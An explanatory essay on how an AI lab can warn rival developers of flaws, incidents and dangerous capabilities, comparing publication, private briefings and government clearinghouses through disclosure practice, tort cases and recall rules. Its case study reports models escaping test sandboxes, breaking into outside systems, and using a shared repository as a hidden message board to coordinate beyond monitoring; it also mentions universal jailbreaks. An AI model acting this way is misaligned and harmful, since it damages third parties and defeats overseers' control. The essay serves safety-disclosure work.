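# How an AI Developer Should Warn Its Rivals of a Danger: Publication, Direct Notification or a Government Clearinghouse

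## What might one AI lab need to warn the others about, and by what routes?

The few companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are known as frontier developers, or labs. Each lab tests its models before release, often with the help of outside contractors, and watches how people use them afterwards. In doing so, a lab sometimes learns of a flaw, a dangerous capability or an incident that other developers would need to know about to prevent serious harm. Such knowledge is called a safety-critical finding. The lab's peer developers are the companies, of any size, whose models may share the danger.

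If we assume that a company owes its competitors a warning, it can give one through three channels. It can tell everyone at once (open publication), tell chosen peers in confidence (a private briefing), or report to a body that sorts such reports and passes them to those who can act (a clearinghouse).

### Why a discovery at one lab concerns the others

Competing developers train their models on much of the same public internet text, use the same basic network design, and shape the models' behaviour with similar rounds of feedback. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests these overlaps may explain why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to miss the same forecasting questions in the same direction. Across 568 questions with known outcomes, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, so the exact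 figures deserve some caution.

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with roughly 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when their makers and designs differed, which is relevant to frontier models because they are the most accurate.

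*Manifold of Failure* (2026) gives evidence more relevant to broken safeguards than wrong exam answers are. It divided model behaviour into a grid of 625 cells and looked for failures in five models, three from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Mistral. All five models failed in 28 cells, and in 64 cells only one did. Meta's and Mistral's models had more failures in common than any other pair, including any two of Anthropic's. Five models are too few for a general rule, but a lab would be unwise to assume that a weakness is limited to its own models.

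Labs also repeat each other's mistakes in training. Both OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally let the programs that score a model's work read its private reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns a high score, and so become harder to monitor.

A shared supplier can expose several labs to the same danger, even if their models have nothing in common. Several labs hire Irregular, a startup, to test how well their models can attack computer systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet during such tests and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Irregular said it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access, according to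 CyberScoop. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that the company had told the model there was no internet connection, so the model at first took real targets for part of the exercise. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found six such cases, affecting three organisations.

A lab can sometimes check whether a rival has the same problem. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's results while OpenAI published its own. But a lab cannot test a competitor's unreleased model, and it may not know which contractors the competitor hires. So it will often have to send a warning without knowing whether the danger applies to the recipient.

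### Flaws, incidents and dangerous capabilities

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a **flaw** as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines the term more loosely, to include any unexpected behaviour outside what the designers intended. That would cover many harmless oddities, which a lab has no reason to report to its rivals.

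In test finding A, a lab discovers a flaw in safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The flaw affects several companies' models.

Longpre and colleagues call flaws of this sort "universal" because they affect many systems at once. The word has a different meaning in "universal jailbreak", which the UK AI Security Institute found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and "universal" here refers to the range of forbidden requests it unlocks in one model. This sense of the word doesn't cover whether the jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, which is the question that matters for finding A.

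An **incident** is an event in the real world that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.

Test finding B is an incident in which a model under test breaks into real computer systems because of a fault in a test environment that a contractor supplied. Several other labs use the same contractor.

Finding B is modeled on the Irregular case. If a lab had noticed the open connection before any model used it, the fault would have been a hazard, the safety engineer's term for conditions that may lead to an incident. The warning to other labs would have been much the same, but more useful because it would have come earlier.

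A **dangerous capability** is a skill that could do serious damage if someone misuses the model or the model escapes human control. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) takes its definition from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The order listed three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human oversight through deception. "Dual-use" means that the same skill may also help defenders. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper thought the current definitions were too vague. A vague definition may lead a cautious company to report everything and another to report nothing because it doubts that the law will protect it.

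In test finding C, a lab partway through training a new model sees an unexpected and dangerous biological capability. No one outside the company knows about it, and the model is unreleased.

A model with a dangerous capability may be working as its designers intended, with no defect to repair. The capability concerns other labs because they may be about to build models that have it too. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its new model was three to six months behind the leading ones, as Transformer noted. If that estimate is about right, a capability that one lab sees in training today could appear elsewhere within the year. Other labs can't count on noticing it themselves, since new capabilities can go undetected for some time.

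### From finder to recipient

Open publication takes the fewest steps. The lab confirms the finding, decides which details to leave out, and releases a paper, a post, an incident report or a system card (the document on tests and risks that accompanies a new model). Staff at another developer read it and check whether they have the same problem.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, suspended all its cyber tests that day, and had identified its three incidents by the next. It published its account on 30 July and told its competitors, "We encourage other AI labs to perform similar reviews." OpenAI did not have to know that Anthropic was exposed, because Anthropic found that out by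 searching its own records.

In a private briefing, the lab that found the danger has to work out, or at least guess, which other labs may share it. It contacts their safety or security teams, agrees on who may see the information, and explains the problem. The recipients test their own models and make repairs. A lab can do this company by company or through an industry body. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit whose members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information.

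With a clearinghouse, the finder lets someone else decide who needs to know. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* sets out a version for the United States. A finder sends evidence to a coordinator inside the government, voluntarily or because the law requires it. The coordinator forwards the important reports to "defenders", mainly the government agencies responsible for the threatened area, but also AI companies and the firms that supply computing power. The aim is to give all of them as much time as possible before the public hears.

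Governments already have safety institutes with some of the necessary expertise. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models, and several labs let them do so before release. But an institute that tests a model may not have the authority to warn the developer's competitors.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems through which people can report problems with AI. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. An outside researcher who finds a universal flaw must therefore notify each company separately, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues built a tool, FLARE-AI, that sends a single report to many recipients at once, though the researcher still decides who receives it.

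### Coordinated disclosure and embargoes

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for about thirty years. When someone finds a flaw in software, announcing it before a fix exists lets attackers use it in the meantime, but keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and later tells the public, on an agreed timetable.

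*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets out the steps of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). It comes from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long managed such cases. A researcher discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against other work, and prepares a repair. Then the parties tell the public, and users install the repair. A coordinator can step in if many vendors share the flaw or if the researcher and the vendor are in dispute. Everyone involved keeps asking "Who else needs to know what, and when?", and the process ends when nobody else needs to know.

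So coordinated disclosure uses the channels in sequence, with a private warning first and publication after it. This suits Finding A fairly well, because each company can strengthen its own safeguards before outsiders learn of the weakness. Unlike with ordinary software, the finder here is itself a vendor, and the other vendors are its competitors. Coordinated disclosure suits Finding C less well, because if there is no defect to repair, the waiting period has to serve some other purpose, such as letting governments prepare defences outside the model.

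The waiting period depends on an embargo, in which those told in confidence agree not to tell others until a set time. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes this as an informal agreement that needs an exact end date. It should involve as few people as the job allows and last between a few days and a few months, because embargoes fail more often as they grow longer or include more people. The parties may not keep extending it to put off publication indefinitely. Adding a newcomer who accepts the terms does not count as a leak, so a lab could still bring in an exposed peer it had left out at first.

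Any participant can walk away from an embargo, and the main penalty is that the others may leave it out next time. A non-disclosure agreement, by contrast, is a contract that a court can enforce. When an embargo ends, the parties are free to publish but do not have to.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", which people often use interchangeably.

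| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually ahead of harm | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among companies, researchers and governments | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities informed and able to oversee | Containing the damage and repairing it |

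The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) represents companies that reporting laws would bind, so it has an interest in the narrow reporting duties its brief argues for. Its distinctions are sound, though. A warning to a competitor is information sharing, whereas an incident report goes to an authority, which may not pass it on. Findings A and C involve no incident yet, so a rule that applies only to incidents would not cover them. The FMF considers voluntary sharing a better way to handle such early signs of trouble. In slides with the same title as the brief, prepared for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the FMF added that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

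Finding B can call for incident response, information sharing and formal reporting. Anthropic was responding to an incident when it halted its tests on 23 July and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Its post of 30 July was information sharing. A formal report to a government authority would have been a further step, and Meta, which had used the same contractor, would have learned from it only if the authority passed it on.

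## What must a warning achieve before the firm has done its duty?

Every lab that had hired Irregular could read Anthropic's post of 30 July, but Anthropic could not tell from publishing it whether the right people at those labs had. Whether publishing is enough depends on how much the duty demands. Courts and regulators have answered similar questions about therapists, asbestos sellers and makers of faulty products. They wrote their rules for other trades, so the rules can illustrate one lab's duty to warn another but do not define it.

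### Three standards, tried on two firms

Under the weakest standard, a firm has done its duty once it sends a warning in any form that others could have read. A stricter standard requires the firm to take steps that are reasonably likely to get the warning to those at risk. New Mexico's model jury instruction on product warnings (NMOneSource, *Warning or directions; means of communication*) comes close to this by requiring a supplier to use a means that "can reasonably be expected to reach" the people using the product. The strictest standard is met only if the warning arrived and the recipient was able to act on it.

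Suppose two labs each discover the same flaw in safeguards, which affects several companies' models. The first lab describes it on page 240 of a system card, in an appendix on test methods, and doesn't mention that it works on other companies' models. The second lab emails a rival's security team, naming the danger in the subject line, attaching the evidence and explaining how to test for the flaw. The rival doesn't reply or change anything.

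| Standard | Finding buried in an appendix | Clear notice that a rival ignores |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sent a warning | Met | Met |
| The firm took steps reasonably likely to reach those at risk | Not met | Met at first; after a silence, only if the firm follows up |
| The warning arrived and the recipient could act on it | Not met, unless someone at a rival happens to find and understand it | Met if someone competent read it; not met if nobody did |

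Sending a warning should not be enough, because by that standard both labs would have done their duty. A lab that found the flaw embarrassing, or didn't mind seeing a rival get into trouble, could post the warning on its least-read page and still claim to have warned everyone.

Receipt prevents the harm, but it is a flawed test of whether a firm has done its duty because it depends partly on luck. Under that test, the first lab would have done its duty by accident if a diligent engineer at a rival had come across the appendix, seen what it implied and fixed the problem. The second lab would have failed if its message had gone to someone who had left the company a month earlier. A rival could also keep the second lab in breach indefinitely by refusing to open its messages.

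The middle standard works better for both labs because it depends on what a firm did with what it knew. It has to be applied again as the firm learns more. On Monday, the second lab can reasonably expect a security team to read a message marked as urgent. If it has heard nothing by Thursday, doing nothing further is no longer reasonable. If the rival has instead read the warning and decided to ignore it, the lab has warned that rival as well as anyone could, and if it still has to do something, that is because other people remain in danger.

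### The therapist who told the police

*Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1976, concerned a psychologist who warned the authorities of a danger but did not warn the person in danger. According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easily identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police and asked them by letter to help have Poddar committed. Officers took Poddar into custody, thought him rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The head of the psychiatry department then asked the police to return the letter and ordered his staff to take no further action to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff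 or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this may mean warning the victim or people likely to tell her, notifying the police, or taking some other step. The therapists had notified the police, but the court still allowed the parents to amend their complaint to claim a failure to warn. It did not find the therapists liable.

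So telling an authority may be enough, but in this case it may not have been. The claim that the court allowed to proceed rested on the therapists knowing afterwards that their attempt to have Poddar confined had failed and that he was at large. Their first channel had seemed reasonable but had visibly not worked, and another was open to them.

The court also threw out the claim against the police officers, whom the therapists had alerted. The officers had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty under this area of law to warn her or anyone else.

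One of the judges, Stanley Mosk, was unconvinced that therapists should have to do more than tell the police. He agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, and he doubted that the parents would win in the end. His view has some merit where the authority can remove the danger alone, as police can when they arrest someone. A regulator with the power to take a rival's model offline might protect people in the same way, even if the rival's engineers never learned the details. A safety institute that tests models by agreement with their makers has no such power.

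Two other parts of the ruling bear on how a lab should warn. A therapist must reveal a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and must do so discreetly, protecting the patient's privacy as far as the purpose allows. The court also accepted that therapists would sometimes give needless warnings, because it judged that the lives other warnings might save justified them. This gives some support to a lab that warns a rival without being sure the rival has the same flaw, though a security team that gets a false alarm every week will stop reading the warnings.

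The analogy has limits. Tarasoff had no means of finding out about the danger herself, whereas a rival lab employs experts, may already know about the flaw, and can run a test to check a warning. That makes a rival easier to warn, but competition adds a difficulty. A therapist gains nothing commercially from a warning, while a lab that tells a competitor to delay a launch might profit from the delay, and the competitor will suspect this. A bare statement that something may be dangerous could be enough for a frightened person but useless to a suspicious rival, who needs evidence that it can reproduce.

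The court in *Tarasoff* described a general rule that nobody has to warn people about a third party's conduct unless a special relationship exists, which in that case was between therapist and patient. A lab has no such relationship with a model that another company built. *Tarasoff* can help determine how to discharge a duty to warn rivals, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that the duty exists.

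### When a firm may rely on someone else to pass the warning on

A company that sells a dangerous raw material often has no way to speak to the people who will end up handling it. American courts have therefore had to decide when a supplier may warn its customer and leave the customer to warn everyone else. Many draw on the *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which courts can choose to adopt. Comment n to section 388 of its second edition (1965) treats a warning to an intermediary as sufficient only if the supplier has reasonable assurance that the information "will reach those whose safety depends on their having it".

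The Supreme Court of California adopted the rule in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Between 1969 and 1979, William Webb, a warehouseman and driver, handled Johns-Manville cement pipe that contained traces of crocidolite. The pipe had no warning label, and nobody told him that the dust could cause cancer. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18% to Special Electric. Special Electric argued that it did not have to warn such a knowledgeable buyer, and the trial judge overturned the verdict against it. The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to do so.

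Johns-Manville had known about the health hazards since the 1930s and had its own research department, but its knowledge did not protect Webb. The court accordingly split the defence into two parts, both of which the supplier must prove. The supplier must have warned the intermediary adequately, or have known that the buyer was expert enough to be aware of the specific danger already. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the intermediary to warn others.

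Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on an intermediary to pass on a warning depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to do so, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly. If the material is extremely dangerous, the supplier may need to ask about the intermediary's warning practices. The intermediary's reputation, any legal duty it has to warn, and its motives also matter. For example, a manufacturer may prefer to keep quiet about a component if a warning would put customers off. The supplier also can't ignore facts that suggest the intermediary won't pass the warning on. Utah's supreme court has adopted the same test of reasonableness, according to the American Law Institute.

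The court discusses a case in which reliance was reasonable. A maker of ski bindings knew that they would not release properly with some untreated plastic boots. It told a rental shop about the problem and explained how to recognise and treat the boots, but did not warn individual skiers. An appeal court accepted that this was enough, partly because the maker had no effective way to reach the skiers and the shop had its own duty to take care.

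For finding B, the obvious intermediary is the contractor whose faulty test environment let a model out. It knows which labs use its service, which the lab that made the finding may not know. But the contractor also has the strongest motive to play the problem down, because its clients may leave. Under comment n, the lab could reasonably start by telling the contractor, but it should ask which clients the contractor has told and when. It should also contact the labs it already knows are clients, which would take only a few phone calls.

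These rules fit a rival lab less well than they fit a warehouse worker. One difference is the rival's expertise, which lets the lab leave the basics out of its warning but doesn't excuse it from warning about the flaw. Under the "sophisticated user" rule, a supplier need not warn trained professionals about dangers that they know or should know. California's test is whether the danger was so widely known in the trade that nobody would expect a specific warning, and a new finding known to only one lab almost certainly fails that test.

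Direct contact is also easier for a frontier lab than for an asbestos broker, which could not have found Webb. The lab can name its main competitors from memory and can usually find someone at each who handles security, so it has a poor excuse for leaving an intermediary to warn them. It has a better excuse with the many smaller companies that build or adapt models, some of which it will never have heard of. Finally, the broker had supplied the asbestos and could be liable for it. A lab has sold its rival nothing, so section 388 can be used to judge the lab's warning but gives the rival no claim against the lab.

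### What product recalls show about direct notice

Recall rules deal most explicitly with the choice between telling people one by one and telling everyone at once. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to announce a recall. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines and Requirements for Mandatory Recall Notices* (2012), a direct notice to specific consumers is the most effective form. The firm should send one to every consumer whose contact details it has or can obtain, and should use at least two forms of notice. A website notice should be clear and prominent, and should appear on the page where visitors first arrive.

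The CPSC's own figures give only imprecise support for direct notice. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives results for 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. The overall correction rate, meaning the share of recalled products that firms refunded, replaced or repaired, was 65%. Williams, a compliance officer at the CPSC, wrote that recalls with direct notice "have proven to be the most effective", but the report gives no separate rates for direct and public notice. The 65% also includes stock held by manufacturers, distributors and shops, which is presumably easier to recover than products in people's homes, so it doesn't show what share of consumers responded.

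A separate CPSC report to Congress found that, across 32 recalls, an average of about 25% of the consumers believed to be using the products contacted the firm. Some of the others may have read the notice and decided to keep using the product more carefully. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit of the agency by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, adds that people may simply throw a cheap product away. A warning can therefore have worked even if the correction rate is low.

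Direct notice may also look more effective than it is, because companies probably hold contact details mainly for owners of expensive or registered products, and those owners may be readier to respond to any notice. It plausibly still works better than a press release, since an owner who gets a letter doesn't have to notice the press release and connect it with a product in their cupboard.

Pollitzer and DiMatteo (2018), in *Draft Federal Register Notice*, distinguished direct notice from "targeted" notice, such as advertisements aimed at a group of likely owners. A lab could take a similar middle option by messaging a mailing list of AI security staff. This would reach more people than individual calls, but the lab would not know whether the person it needed to reach was on the list.

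The rules for food and drug recalls are closer to the case of two labs, because they cover notices between businesses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recall communications*, a firm must promptly notify each business that it supplied directly. The message should be brief, explain the hazard and what to do, and leave out promotional material and irrelevant qualifications. It should also give recipients an easy way to report whether they have any of the product. The firm should confirm phone calls in writing or document them, and write again where necessary to those who don't answer. Recipients who have passed the product on should extend the recall to their own customers.

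This is a good model for following up an unanswered warning, and a lab could easily adapt it. With finding B, other labs' models might be attacking real systems that same day, so the lab could write to a rival's security address in the morning, phone in the afternoon, and try a senior executive in the evening. If that failed, it could ask the Frontier Model Forum or a safety institute to make contact. Finding C, a dangerous capability in a model still in training, might allow days between attempts. The lab can stop once a competent person at the rival confirms receiving the warning, or once the remaining routes would spread the danger more than they would help.

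The sender needs to think harder about what reply to request than it would in a food recall. A supermarket has little reason to hide that it stocks a contaminated product, but a lab may not want a competitor to know that its model has a serious flaw, especially before a launch. If the sender asks whether the rival is affected, the rival's lawyers may advise it to say nothing, and the sender won't know whether the message arrived. It is better to ask only for confirmation that the right person has read and understood the warning.

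Recalls also differ from warnings between labs. The recalling firm made the product and can offer a refund or a repair, but a lab can't repair a model that belongs to someone else. Recall notices go to thousands or millions of people with no technical training, which is why the guidelines call for simple language. A lab may have only a dozen recipients, all experts, and could phone them all in a morning. The cost of direct notice is an obstacle for a maker of cheap goods but is close to nothing for a lab.

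### Is it enough to tell the government?

A lab might prefer to report once to a government body and leave the rest to officials, and there is an argument that this would fulfill its duty.

1. The lab must take reasonable steps to get the warning to those who can prevent the harm.
2. It may take those steps through an intermediary, provided that it can reasonably rely on the intermediary to pass the warning on.
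3. A government body has the contacts and expertise to identify and reach the right developers.
4. The body will pass the warning on, in time and in a form that they can use.
5. So the lab has done its duty once it has told the government body.

The first premise is the middle standard above, and the second is comment n. The third premise is often plausible. An institute that tests several companies' unreleased models may know about exposures that no competitor could, and a rival may believe an official more readily than it believes another lab. This third premise is weaker for developers abroad, who may have no dealings with that government.

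The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and there are several reasons to doubt it as a general rule. The police in *Tarasoff* received a warning, acted on it briefly and told the victim nothing. An agency can also have more reports than it can handle. GAO found that the CPSC, with just over 500 staff, did not follow its own procedures for putting the riskiest new cases first. Nor did it centrally track whether firms had sent in their monthly progress reports on recalls, and only 61% of firms had submitted them more than three-quarters of the time. A legal mandate to protect the public therefore doesn't guarantee prompt action on every report. An AI safety institute might behave differently, but it is far from settled whether today's institutes would pass a warning on.

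Delay is a problem even when an agency works well. After the CPSC opens a case on a suspected defect, its staff evaluate the evidence, make a preliminary finding and negotiate a plan with the company. The time these steps take affects how soon anyone starts to reduce the hazard, and complex cases take significantly longer. If an AI agency insisted on confirming finding B before telling anyone, the incident might be over before the agency finished.

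The recall system also suggests that reporting a danger to the government is normally only the first step in a firm's duty. Companies must tell the CPSC immediately when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. In a recall, they then work with the agency to notify consumers and provide a remedy.

An agency's motives also matter, as an intermediary's do in *Webb*. A safety institute sells no competing model, so it lacks the commercial motive of the contractor in finding B. But it may depend on labs' voluntary cooperation and hesitate to share one lab's secrets with the others. If the finding is a capability with military uses, other parts of the government may want to keep it secret. A statute requiring the agency to forward warnings would make the fourth premise much stronger, since people are generally entitled to expect others to obey the law unless they have reason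 to know otherwise.

Before the lab relies on the body, it can ask which developers the body will contact, by when, and whether it will confirm that it has contacted them. If the answers are satisfactory and the confirmation comes, one report may well be enough. If the body says it has no power to tell competitors, or doesn't reply, the lab knows that its warning may have gone no further than the body. The lab is then in much the same position as the therapists after Poddar's release, and should warn its rivals by another route.

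### If the duty is to the public

Someone might object that the lab owes its competitors nothing, because its duty is to the people a dangerous model could hurt. A government represents those people, so the lab has warned the right party when it tells the government, and its rivals can look after themselves.

The objection may be right about who benefits from the duty, but the person who benefits need not be the one who is warned. In *Tarasoff* the court noted that a doctor must warn a patient whose illness or medication makes it dangerous to drive. The warning protects other road users, but the doctor gives it to the patient because the patient can choose not to drive. A rival lab is in the patient's position because its engineers, unlike the public, can strengthen the safeguards on its models. The rival is more like this patient than like Tarasoff herself, since it controls the source of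 the danger and may not be the victim.

Treating the duty as one owed to the public changes what the lab should do. The lab need only tell the rival what is necessary to prevent harm, even if more detail would be commercially useful. The rival can't release the lab from the duty by saying it isn't interested. If the rival reads a clear warning about a grave danger and refuses to act, the public is no safer, and the lab may have to go to the government or publish. Sometimes the people at risk can protect themselves, and the lab should warn them directly. For example, Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and those organisations could check for damage regardless of what other labs did.

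### Five criteria for a channel

A firm deciding between publication, a private briefing and a clearinghouse can compare them on reach, speed, usefulness, containment and proof of receipt. How much each criterion matters depends on the finding.

Reach is the share of exposed developers who will get the warning. A channel that covers five of the six largest labs has poor reach if the flaw is most dangerous in models from small companies with few safeguards. For finding B, the relevant group is the contractor's clients, whatever their size.

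To judge a warning's speed, the firm should count the time from when it has enough evidence to justify the warning until the recipient can act, including any time an intermediary spends checking the report and deciding whom to tell. The firm should compare this total with how soon harm could occur. A two-week delay might be tolerable for finding C if the nearest competitor is months behind, but not for finding B if a second model could break into real systems tonight.

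A useful warning lets the recipient work out whether it has the problem and what to do about it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, consumer recall notices must describe the product, the hazard and the remedy. A lab's engineers will get more from a test they can run, a list of the conditions under which the flaw appears, and the name of someone who can answer questions. Firms often remove such details before they publish, so a public notice can reach everybody and still leave them unable to act.

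Containment means keeping dangerous details away from people who don't need them. The therapist's obligation to be discreet is one version of this. A lab can limit how many people it tells and how much it tells each of them. For instance, it could give a rival's biosecurity lead the facts about finding C and tell the rest of the company only that a review is under way. Containment often conflicts with reach, and both matter more when the danger is grave.

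Proof that a warning arrived lets the firm know when to follow up and lets others check its claim to have done its duty. In *Webb* the supplier had to prove that it had reason to rely on its intermediary, and a lab that expects people to accept its word should meet a similar standard by keeping a record of what it sent, when, to whom, and what came back. A reply from a rival's security team shows that the team has read the warning, which a web page's visitor count can't show.

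## How well does open publication warn other labs?

A public warning about finding B can reach all the contractor's clients and companies the lab would never have thought to tell. After Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the July attack on its systems, the security software company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to alerts that its customers could switch on. Elastic was promoting its own products, but the alerts may still help companies that no AI lab would have briefed.

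Publication also lets outside researchers and journalists check a warning for mistakes, and a false alarm would publicly embarrass the sender. A rival therefore has less reason to distrust a competitor's public warning than a private one.

A prominent post also makes it hard for a rival to claim later that it wasn't warned. Anthropic's post of 30 July named Irregular as the contractor, so another client that kept using the same faulty test environment in August would have had little excuse if its model had then broken into a real system.

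### The incidents of 2026 in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Models that OpenAI is testing break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice without knowing whose model attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own models and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own test records |
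| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular; Hugging Face publishes its detailed timeline |
| 28 July | OpenAI names the software through which its models escaped |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses a separate breach, during a test involving Irregular |
| 5 August | Meta confirms a breach during a test by Irregular |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside reviewers publish theirs |
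| 16 September | OpenAI announces deadlines for disclosing incidents |
| About 19 September | Google confirms a similar case from a test in May |

### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) only three days after the attack ended. The company advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It described an autonomous system that had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived test environments, but it did not know which AI model was behind it.

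OpenAI responded to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack, but the company assumed the notice was about someone else's models. This is understandable, since the description would also have fitted a criminal using a jailbroken or freely downloadable model, and Hugging Face had suggested both possibilities.

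OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July for a different reason. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had left on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had replaced two of the same credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. The two companies therefore solved the case by comparing evidence in private. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face already had the server name on 16 July. If it did, sending the name to OpenAI then could have saved several days. Those days mattered because the models were attacking OpenAI's internal networks until 19 July.

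OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, a day after making the connection. OpenAI (2026) identified the test as ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws, and said it had run the test without the filters used in its products. The models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetches and stores software packages. OpenAI did not name the program, Artifactory, until 28 July. It had already told the program's maker, JFrog, about the flaw, so the delay presumably gave JFrog time to prepare a fix and kept attackers from looking for the flaw. But any other lab using Artifactory had to wait a week to learn that it should check its own copy.

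AI executives wanted more information than the first notice gave. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after its first notice. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

The full account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was much more useful to an engineer at another lab. It explained that models in supposedly separate tests had used Artifactory as a message board to share passwords and divide up the work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI had software that could check the models' reasoning for signs of trouble but had not run it on these tests.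 The company estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

Another lab could use this information to look for hidden messages between its own models, remove impossible tasks, and extend its monitoring to internal tests. Some of the findings took weeks of analysis, but OpenAI knew about the message board by 20 July, when its staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the models had used for it. OpenAI could have told other labs to look for similar boards long before the report was ready, but it did not mention the board in its public notice of 21 July or in the updates of 28 and 29 July. It presented some of its findings at Black Hat, a security conference, before the report came out. Even then, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging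 Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

The longest delay came before any of these publications. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw a model using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant the board was. OpenAI could not have warned other labs through any channel until it recognised the danger.

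### Did each disclosure lead to the next?

In one case, publication clearly led another lab to find a problem it had missed. Anthropic said that OpenAI's notice of 21 July prompted the review that uncovered its three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for up to three months. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed them either. We have only Anthropic's word that the notice prompted the review, but the dates are consistent with that.

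Anthropic's models had not broken out of a closed environment as OpenAI's had, so a test for the Artifactory flaw would have found nothing. OpenAI's notice helped mainly by leading Anthropic to ask more broadly whether any of its models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have, though it probably also helped that the attack on Hugging Face was major news. A notice can therefore be worth publishing straight away even if it is too vague to help anyone repair a particular flaw.

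The evidence that Anthropic's publication had the same effect on other labs is weaker. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta as saying it "learned of this when Irregular notified us", so Meta credits a private message from Irregular, the contractor. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report, quotes Irregular as calling the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular added that no issues remained open.

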